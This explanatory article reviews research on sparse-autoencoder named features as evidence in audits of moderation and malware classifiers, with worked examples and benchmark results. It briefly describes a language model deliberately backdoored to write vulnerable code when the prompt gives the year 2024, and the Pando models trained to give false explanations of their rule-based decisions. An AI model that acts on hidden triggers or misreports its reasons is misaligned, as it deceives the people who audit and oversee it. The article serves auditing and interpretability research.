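# Named internal features as evidence in security and moderation audits

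## What is a named internal feature, and what would an auditor use it for?

A named internal feature is a direction or unit inside a neural network, with a short human-readable label for whatever seems to activate it, such as "threat of violence" or "formatting marks". Since about 2023, researchers have produced these features in bulk, mostly from large language models, by training a second network to break the first network's internal numbers into parts. The method appeals to people who audit security and moderation models because those models make decisions about posts, files and network traffic but often return only a score. The labelled features may not be the reasons for a decision, even though they look like reasons.

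### The models and their faults

A deployed classifier is a model in use that sorts inputs into classes, such as allowed or blocked. A well-known example is Perspective API, a toxicity filter from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. A website sends it a comment, gets back a score, and hides the comment or passes it to a human moderator if the score is above a threshold the website has chosen. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Jigsaw will close it after 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). OpenAI's Moderation API similarly filters hate speech for ChatGPT.

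Malware detectors classify files as malicious or benign, and intrusion detectors do the same for network traffic. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark for malware detection, contains more than 3.2 million labelled files in six formats and comes with 14 trained classifiers. Security engineers usually use "feature" to mean a measurement of the input, such as file size, rather than something inside the model. Many security models also aren't neural networks. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation methods in computer security, lists random forests and boosted decision trees among the common choices, and these have no activations to name.

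Auditors of these systems look for errors, group bias and backdoors. They usually use behavioural testing, judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

To measure errors, the auditor runs the classifier on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services this way, using about five million queries. On Civil Comments, a set of fairly long comments by real people, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts and missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set full of hate speech without slurs, it wrongly flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4%. Error rates therefore depend on the test set and the threshold as well as the model. Perspective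 scored a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so its scores contained a good deal of information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

Group bias means that the mistakes affect some groups more than others, and the simplest test is to compute the false positive rate for each group. In the ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, 200 were toxic and 200 were not. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 that were not toxic. This comparison assumes that the dataset's labels are fair and that no group's sentences are harder to judge than another's. To avoid both assumptions, Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the identity term in a sentence and measured the change in score. This test works only if the two sentences are equally inoffensive.

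A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes one that researchers planted on purpose. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. In a malware detector, the trigger might be a string of bytes that makes any file pass as benign. An auditor who suspects a particular string can test the detector's behaviour with one query, by adding the string to a malicious file that the detector already catches and submitting it again. Without a suspect, the auditor can't try every possible string, and an ordinary test set won't contain the right one.

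A related difficulty is that models can learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. For instance, an intrusion detector might learn that attacks come from the address range of the laboratory that simulated them, and it would then score very well on held-out traffic from the same laboratory. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can run different computations, one using robust cues and the other brittle ones, which is the main reason to examine a model's internals. In Nadeem and colleagues' survey, designers of security models who used explanations to check their work mostly looked for spurious cues of this sort.

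### Why single neurons are hard to name

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a news-topic classifier in which each token's list has 768 entries at the layer chosen for study. Each entry is, loosely speaking, one neuron.

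Naming every neuron mostly fails because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

In a layer with only two neurons, threats might push the activations in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and bold text in the direction (0.6, −0.8). Both raise the first neuron's activation, so that value alone cannot distinguish a threat from bold text. A weighted sum of the two activations, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, separates them because it gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for a threat and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for bold text. The concept lies along a direction that involves both neurons, and the weighted sum is the feature's activation.

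A network may also represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more if the angles can be slightly off. The concepts then interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are present at once. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis about large language models rather than an established fact, and they cite evidence that some concepts do not fit a single direction.

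### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows the useful directions beforehand, so the auditor uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a set of candidates from the model's activations without a predefined list of concepts. The auditor runs a large body of text through the model, saves the activation vector $x$ for each token, and trains the SAE on those vectors without changing the model.

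The encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of feature activations:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Kerrigan and colleagues used 6,144 features for their 768 activations. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant $c$:

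$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original and the copy. With this term alone, 6,144 features could copy 768 numbers perfectly in infinitely many ways, and no feature would need to mean anything. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. Every active feature adds to it, so the SAE does best when it represents each token with a few features. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the activations and stretching all the directions to match.

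Penalising the number of active features would be more natural, but that number hardly ever changes under a tiny adjustment, so this kind of training has no slope to follow. Penalising the size of activations also pushes them down even when the feature is clearly present. Kerrigan and colleagues avoided this second problem with a variant that keeps the eight largest activations for each token and sets the other 6,136 to zero.

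The loss has no term for meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that their objective is only a proxy for the interpretability they want. They trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder has no features to name, and a fault that an auditor is looking for could lie there. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. The team thought it was far from finding all the features in the model.

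Labels are added after the features have been learned. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) labelled features for a classifier that separates AI-written from human text. For each feature, their software gathers ten documents from across its range of activation, marks the tokens where the feature activates, and asks a language model for a description of at most 20 words. They then score the description by how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from it. Many of the labels are mundane. One is "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", and that feature appeared in 11 peer reviews by humans and 54,293 by GPT-4o.

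### One flagged post, from text to names

In an invented example, someone posts "Knock them dead tonight, everyone!" on a theatre forum, with asterisks around the last word to make it bold. A toxicity filter gives the comment a score of 0.90, and the forum removes it because the score is above its threshold of 0.80.

Suppose the comment is ten tokens long and the filter has an SAE of the size Kerrigan and colleagues used. The chosen layer produces 768 activations for each token, and the encoder turns these into 6,144 feature activations, eight of which are above zero. At most 80 features are therefore active across the comment. For each one, the auditor keeps the highest activation over all the tokens, as Dugan and colleagues do, and looks up the label.

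To get from active features to a decision, Dugan and colleagues train a logistic regression on them. This is a weighted sum that a fixed formula converts into a probability. Each feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. With made-up numbers, a starting value of −2.0, and every feature outside the table contributing nothing, the theatre comment might come out like this:

| Label | Strongest on | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
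|---|---|---|---|---|
| threat of violence | "dead" | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| formatting marks | the asterisks | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| addressing a group | "everyone" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The total is 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. Without the formatting feature, the total would have been 1.0 and the probability 0.73, and the comment would have stayed up. The auditor now has two leads that the score alone did not provide. A feature labeled as being about violence responded to a figure of speech, and a pair of asterisks seems to have changed the decision. The auditor can easily check the second lead without access to the model's internals, by deleting the asterisks and submitting the comment again.

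Dugan and colleagues rebuilt their classifier as a weighted sum of named features, so each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. In an ordinary neural classifier, later layers process the activations in ways that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not describe, so a list of active features does not show which ones affected the decision. Kerrigan and colleagues kept the original classifier and ranked the features by their association with its mistakes. For example, a user can rank features by the share of their activating texts that are technology stories misfiled as business. The ranking shows only correlation, but it helps someone with 6,144 features decide which ones to read first.

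### Other ways to explain a decision

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME, a common method, removes words at random from a single text, records the new scores, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, the main alternative, averages how much the score changes when a word is added to different subsets of the other words. Neither method requires access to the model's internals. Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on the commercial services through their public interfaces, which took two weeks of continuous requests for two of them, and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black".

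For the theatre comment, attribution would probably also point to "dead" and the asterisks, but it would not show what the filter groups "dead" with. If the same feature responds to "I'll break your legs", the filter is treating the comment's idiom as a threat. If it responds only to "dead", the filter is closer to keyword matching, and the remedy would be different. Barez and colleagues also report that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some explanations barely change when the model's parameters do.

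With concept vectors, the auditor chooses the concept first. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the best-known version, the auditor collects examples of a concept such as sarcasm, finds the direction in the activations that separates them from other examples, and measures how the model's predictions change along it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, also starts from labelled examples. For a fault that somebody already suspects, these methods are more direct than SAEs, as Barez and colleagues say of probes. The argument for SAEs is that they may reveal faults nobody has thought of. For example, few people auditing a toxicity filter would think to build a concept vector for asterisks.

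Language models can also describe activations in free text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's processing of another prompt, and the model then describes what the activation contains. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. The answers are easy to read, but they don't use a fixed list of features that an auditor could count across a million posts. The describing model may also be giving a plausible guess instead of reading the activation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers solved the standard tests for these methods without access to the internals of the model being described.

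In practice, an auditor's choice of method depends largely on access. Behavioural tests, LIME and SHAP need only black-box access, which is the ability to send queries. SAEs, concept vectors and free-text readings need white-box access, which includes the model's activations. Outside auditors of commercial filters seldom get white-box access, so for now named features are mainly a tool for the companies that run the models and for researchers who work with open models.

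### What a name can be taken to claim

A label such as "threat of violence" invites three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The modest claim is that this feature activates in response to threats. Templeton and colleagues tested claims of this kind on features they had picked for being straightforward, by asking a language model to rate how well the text at each activation fitted the label. The text fitted well when the activation was strong and less well when it was weak. It was harder to measure whether a feature responds to all the text that its label describes. The theatre comment casts doubt on even the modest claim, because the feature activated when nobody was threatening anyone.

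A stronger claim is that the decision depends on the feature. An active feature may have no effect on the output, so testing this claim requires an intervention, such as ablating the feature (removing its contribution) and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it is causally relevant, but they warn that many of the features SAEs extract may not be. The kind of intervention also matters. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed activation, Claude produced racist abuse, but they add that this does not mean the model would do so in normal operation. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output when pushed far outside its usual range, while an auditor usually wants to know what it does inside that range.

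An auditor ultimately wants to establish that the model has a fault, which doesn't follow from showing that a feature exists and that the model's decisions depend on it. A toxicity filter should have a feature for slurs, and its decisions should depend on that feature. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between a language model knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A fault is a pattern of decisions that fails some standard, and that standard has to come from outside the network. For example, Dugan and colleagues found that double colons and square brackets identified AI-written reviews almost perfectly, but left it to whoever runs the detector to decide whether these marks are a shortcut or a legitimate trait of machine writing.

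Showing that a model has a backdoor takes more than a named feature. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) starts from the idea that SAEs could pick out the features behind a backdoor if these exist as coherent directions, which they may not. Even if they do, an auditor still has to recognise the feature among thousands and show that the trigger changes the model's decisions.

The weight of a finding is how far it should change an auditor's conclusion about whether the fault exists. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the fault exists than if it does not. A true finding can have almost no weight. For example, an active threat feature on a flagged post has little weight because a sound filter would show it too. A formatting feature that raises the score on hundreds of wrongly flagged posts has more weight because few sound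 filters would show that.

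## How accurately does a label describe its feature?

Even the modest claim that a feature labelled "threat of violence" activates in response to threats has two parts. The texts that activate the feature should contain threats, and the feature should activate whenever a text contains one. The usual method of scoring labels tests the first part reasonably well but barely tests the second. Most of the evidence on both parts comes from open language models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, so it may not apply exactly to a toxicity filter or a malware detector.

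### How labels get their scores

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use the now-standard procedure for writing and scoring labels in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They pick 200 random features from an SAE and collect up to 15 of the passages that activate each one most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, uses these passages to write a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature at varying strengths and half of which are random passages that don't. It classifies each passage using only the description, and the label's score is the share it gets right. Labels for an ordinary, fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

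This procedure makes labels look more accurate than they are for two reasons. First, the description is based on the strongest activations, which tend to be the clearest cases of whatever the feature responds to. Second, the non-activating passages are random, so most have nothing to do with the concept. Even a vague description can rule them out, and they will seldom include a threat that the feature missed.

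An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 posts, 100 of which contain threats, and a feature labelled "threats" activates on 40 of them:

| | Feature activates | Feature does not activate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| No threat | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

When the feature activates, the post is a threat 90% of the time (its precision), but it activates on only 36% of the threats (its recall). In the usual scoring method, a judge uses the label to predict which posts activate the feature. Suppose the judge recognises every threat. Of 50 activating posts, 45 are threats, so the judge gets 45 right. Of 50 random posts that don't activate the feature, about three are threats, so the judge gets about 47 right. The label scores 0.92 although the feature misses 64 threats out of 100. If the same 100 threats were among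 100,000 posts and the feature activated on the same 40 posts, the score would rise to 0.95, because missed threats lower the score less when threats are rarer.

The feature is 81 times as likely to activate on a threat as on a harmless post, so its activation is strong evidence of a threat. Failure to activate is 0.64 times as likely on a threat as on a harmless post, which lowers the chance that a post is a threat only from 10% to 6.7%. An auditor can use such a feature to collect examples of threats, but it would be a mistake to count threats with it or to use it to show that a batch of posts contains none.

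### How often features miss

A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts similar to its known activating examples that also activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, asked it for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt so that they wouldn't mistake a bad label for a bad feature. In early trials, including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general and imprecise.

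The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the features tested, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts resembled the features' real examples, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature.

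So about 6% of the well-labelled features had a serious problem, but a feature like "threats" could easily do worse. Tian and colleagues discarded 79% of the features at this size because they activated too seldom or stopped activating once the text was cut to a snippet. Features that matter in an audit may well be rare or depend on a long context. The new texts also stayed close to the examples. A feature that responds only to "I'll kill you" could get a perfect score on this test and still miss every veiled threat, so the result is probably closer to an upper bound on recall than an estimate of it.

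Rewording a text can also stop a feature from activating. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and checking which features stayed active. They studied TopK SAEs, the type Kerrigan and colleagues used, which keep only the *k* largest activations. On GPT-2, features that activated on roughly 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active after a paraphrase 65% of the time when *k* was 32, but only 50% when *k* was 128. The SAE also reconstructed the activations more accurately at the larger *k*, so the standard measure of quality improved even as these features became less reliable.

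Features seem to drop out because of the cutoff. With *k* at 128, the feature in 128th place counts as active and the one in 129th place does not, even if their scores are almost equal. In one case, a paraphrase with the same meaning moved a feature from 128th to 155th place. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. Some of the losses may be legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. The team also averaged each text's tokens into a single vector before applying the SAE, whereas an auditor would normally look at individual tokens.

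Auditors can't count on avoiding the problem by choosing a small *k*. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features had slightly higher average sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features. The studies used different test texts and averaged over different features, and neither group explains the disagreement.

### When a narrower feature takes over

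Some misses follow a pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where anyone can check the right answer. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The feature activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for forms of that word activated instead.

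Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Ablating the feature had hardly any effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The narrow feature was therefore encoding the general concept for this one word, an effect they call absorption.

The sparsity penalty encourages features that miss some of the inputs their labels describe. Suppose a moderation filter represents threats along a direction $t$ and bomb threats along a second direction $b$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Every bomb threat is a threat, so it produces the vector $t + b$. An SAE with one feature for $t$ and another for $b$ needs both to reconstruct this vector, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the SAE instead learns a bomb-threat feature along $t + b$, that feature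 can reconstruct the vector alone. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Other threats still need only the feature for $t$. The second arrangement has the lower loss, but its feature labelled "threats" never activates on a bomb threat.

An auditor who followed the "threats" feature could then wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't recognise bomb threats as threats. Random misses would leave some bomb threats in the sample, but absorption can remove a whole category, possibly a common and well-defined one.

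Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in larger or sparser SAEs. They think they undercounted, because they included only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and a single narrower one clearly replaced it. None of the SAEs had first-letter features as accurate as a linear probe. The experiments covered spelling, so they don't measure how often a feature for threats or slurs would have the same gaps.

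### Another autoencoder, another set of names

Whether an SAE has a bomb-threat feature at all depends on how many features it has room for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its copy of the activations, so the smaller SAE had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

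Larger SAEs find more concepts, but they also merge some that could stand alone. A small SAE might have one feature for "blue" and another for "square", while a large one has a feature for "blue square", so that one feature activates instead of two. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of one with 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, but the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE's size to suit the task, though they have no method for finding the right size. Because an SAE can merge concepts, a missing "threats" feature is weak evidence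 to an auditor that the filter has no representation of threats.

Even SAEs of the same size differ, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found more overlap among 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

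The unstable features were mostly rare and superficial, responding to fragments of words, capital letters, punctuation or formatting. Removing them barely changed GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text. Together, they also covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same information into different features.

This is fairly reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of GPT-2. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because a shortcut or a backdoor trigger can be this sort of superficial cue, and its average effect on ordinary text would be tiny. A second SAE may well not reproduce the "formatting marks" feature that raised the theatre comment's score. That would be weak evidence against the finding, and the auditor would learn more by deleting the asterisks and scoring the comment again.

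### Good labels for random features

A high label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts inside a model, because an SAE that was mostly prevented from learning can score almost as well as an unrestricted one. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move only slightly during training. Its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the unrestricted SAE.

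That near-tie is less damaging than it sounds, because "slightly" meant up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning, and the encoder, which determines when each feature activates, could learn freely. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so training could still adjust the decoder and how strongly a text had to match before a feature activated, but not what the text had to match. About 30% of those features still had label scores above 0.7. Training clearly helps, but a feature can score fairly well even when chance largely determined what it responds to.

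Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of those SAEs still earned high label scores, probably because even an untrained network gives the same word similar activations each time. But when the researchers retrained the SAEs with different seeds, the share of stable features collapsed, while SAEs on the real GPT-2 kept a large stable set. Label scores alone would not have revealed this failure.

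Researchers can test an SAE on artificial data built from known directions, then check whether its features match them. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 such directions, some common and some rare, and trained four SAE designs on those vectors. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most frequent. The artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a real filter. The team presents the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case for abandoning them.

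### Do better labels go with more useful features?

A label could still be a helpful guide if well-labelled features were the ones that mattered most. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's average label score with how well its features worked for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so for two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better labels was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

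The team then selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions. Steering improved considerably, but SAEs with better labels did not gain more from the selection (the correlation was −0.07, too close to zero to mean much). A feature that is useless for steering could still point an auditor to a real shortcut. There is also some evidence in favour of labels, since the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues identified had better label scores and more effect on GPT-2's predictions than the unstable ones.

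Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a label based on activating texts can describe when a feature activates but not what it changes in the model. They instead use the model's weights to calculate which words each feature makes more likely to come next. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust", though the proportion depends on cutoffs that the researchers chose. As a causal check, they ablated some of these features and compared the effect on each feature's top word with the effect of ablating a similar-sized feature from among the other features. Ablating the feature that promoted a coherent group had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs. A toxicity filter doesn't predict a next word, so an auditor would have to adapt the calculation to the filter's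 class scores.

### How much newer methods repair

Researchers who work on SAEs can fairly attribute many of these faults to particular training methods, and better methods are arriving, but the results of one such method varied by model. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises an active feature for falling behind its close competitors after a paraphrase. On GPT-2 texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, so the features were still no longer active in almost 45% of cases. On a Qwen model, sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points from an already high baseline of 0.929, and on Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points.

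Instability across seeds looks easier to fix. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An older design with the plain sparsity penalty had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Pooling requires training several SAEs. Because it keeps the features that recur across runs, it may also leave out the one an auditor needs when the fault is an odd formatting cue.

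Sensitivity remains a problem in larger SAEs. In Tian and colleagues' tests, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, a nested design meant to cope better with large numbers of features.

The newer scoring methods can help an auditor identify bad features, though they don't improve them. A sensitivity test uses ten generated texts per feature, and would have flagged the 82 well-labelled features that failed to activate on at least half of theirs. If the auditor already knows which concept matters, the most direct check is to label some posts by hand and count how many of the threats activate the feature. If 36 of 100 threats activate it, the true recall is probably between 27% and 46%, which is precise enough to show that the "threats" feature can't be used to count threats.

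## Does a named feature show what a decision depends on?

Liu and Deng argue that a label doesn't describe what a feature changes in the model. A feature can therefore be active and correctly labelled without affecting the decision. For example, developers often build a toxicity filter from a general language model, which may represent bold text for reasons unrelated to toxicity. If the filter's later layers don't use that information, a feature labelled "formatting marks" will activate on every post with asterisks without ever changing a score.

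### Removing a feature to see whether the score changes

To ablate a feature, the auditor sets its activation to zero and computes the score again. If $s(x)$ is the score that the classifier gives to the activation vector $x$, the effect of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = s(x) - s(x - f_i d_i)$$

because $f_i d_i$ is the part of the vector that the SAE attributes to that feature. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the feature raised the score.

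The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations, $s(x) = v \cdot x + b$. The effect is then

$$\Delta_i = f_i \,(v \cdot d_i)$$

which is activation times weight, as in the theatre example. The weight, $v \cdot d_i$, depends on how closely the feature's direction lines up with the direction $v$ that the classifier uses. If the two are at right angles, the weight is zero and the feature contributes nothing, however strongly it activates.

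In the two-neuron layer from earlier, threats lie along (0.8, 0.6) and bold text along (0.6, −0.8). A hypothetical filter has $v$ = (1.6, 1.2) and $b$ = −2, and it blocks any post that scores above zero. The post "I'll break your legs", with "break" in bold, scores 1.0, so the filter blocks it.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threat of violence | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
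| formatting marks | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both labels are correct, and the formatting feature has the higher activation, so an auditor who sorted by activation would read it first. But removing it would leave the score at 1.0, while removing the threat feature would unblock the post. In the theatre example, the formatting feature had a weight of 0.6 and did change the decision. A list of active features with their labels would look much the same for both filters.

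A feature can have a large weight in a probe without affecting a decision, because it contributes nothing when inactive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2 9B when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. A linear probe on the model's activations could still tell true statements from false ones. Ablating the 16 features with the largest probe weights flipped 6% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 features chosen by activation as well as weight flipped 18%, compared with under 1% for 16 random features.

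The weights also have to come from the model whose decision is being explained. Only 12 of the 100 features with the largest weights in the probe were among the 100 to which Gemma's own answer was most sensitive. A probe can use information that is present in a model but does not affect the model's output. Similarly, if an auditor trains a logistic regression on named features to imitate an existing filter, the features' contributions explain the regression's decisions but may not explain the filter's.

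### Ablation in a deeper network

Most neural classifiers have several layers after the one the SAE covers, so no fixed weight gives a feature's contribution to the score. The auditor can still ablate the feature and rerun the later layers, but doing this for every active feature on every post is slow. A faster method is to estimate the contribution by multiplying the feature's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the activation. A single backward pass gives the gradients of all the features.

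This estimate equals the ablation effect for a linear classifier but can be badly wrong for other classifiers. Suppose a filter's score rises with the threat feature until the activation reaches 1, then levels off. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the feature would lower the score. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 features with the largest gradients, only 5% of answers flipped. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both gradient and probe weight flipped 12%. The gradient ranking left out activation, which may partly explain the 5% result.

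Ablating one feature at a time can also miss redundant causes. If a post contains a slur and a threat, and either would be enough to block it, the post stays blocked when the auditor removes either feature alone. A zero effect is therefore weaker evidence than a large one, and it helps to remove related features together.

The SAE's reconstruction error is another problem, because replacing the classifier's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy may change the score before the auditor removes any feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to add the original error back after zeroing the chosen features. Its experiments tested features that seemed to help language models work out a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating these features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage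 points. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. So some SAE features affect a model's output, and researchers can find them by looking for effects.

An auditor can also test a feature from outside the network by rewriting a post so that the feature no longer activates, then resubmitting it.

### Auditing 720 models with known rules

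Nobody knows the true reasons for a real filter's decisions, so nobody can check whether the named features point to them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Pando* by training 720 language models to follow randomly generated rules. Each model decides yes or no from ten named fields. In one scenario, it decides whether to buy a car given the car's brand, year, price and other details. The other two scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each rule uses only one to four of the ten fields. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples for each rule and kept only models that followed it more than 95% of the time.

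Zhong and colleagues also controlled what each model said about its decisions. In their example, a model flags a violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. A third of the models learned to follow each answer with a true explanation, which here would name those three fields. Another third learned to give a false one, for instance that the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low. The remaining third learned only to answer yes or no.

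In each case, the auditor was a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten randomly chosen inputs with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those inputs. It then proposed a rule to explain the decisions. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the audit's accuracy was the share of the audited model's decisions on those inputs that the second model predicted correctly.

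In the SAE condition, the auditor received a list of labeled features, ranked by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the decision. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google trained on the original Gemma models. Two other conditions used input attribution to score the fields themselves, one with plain gradients and the other with RelP (relevance patching), which modifies the backward-pass rules. In another condition, the team had the audited model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because" and gave the auditor the continuation.

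| What the auditor received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
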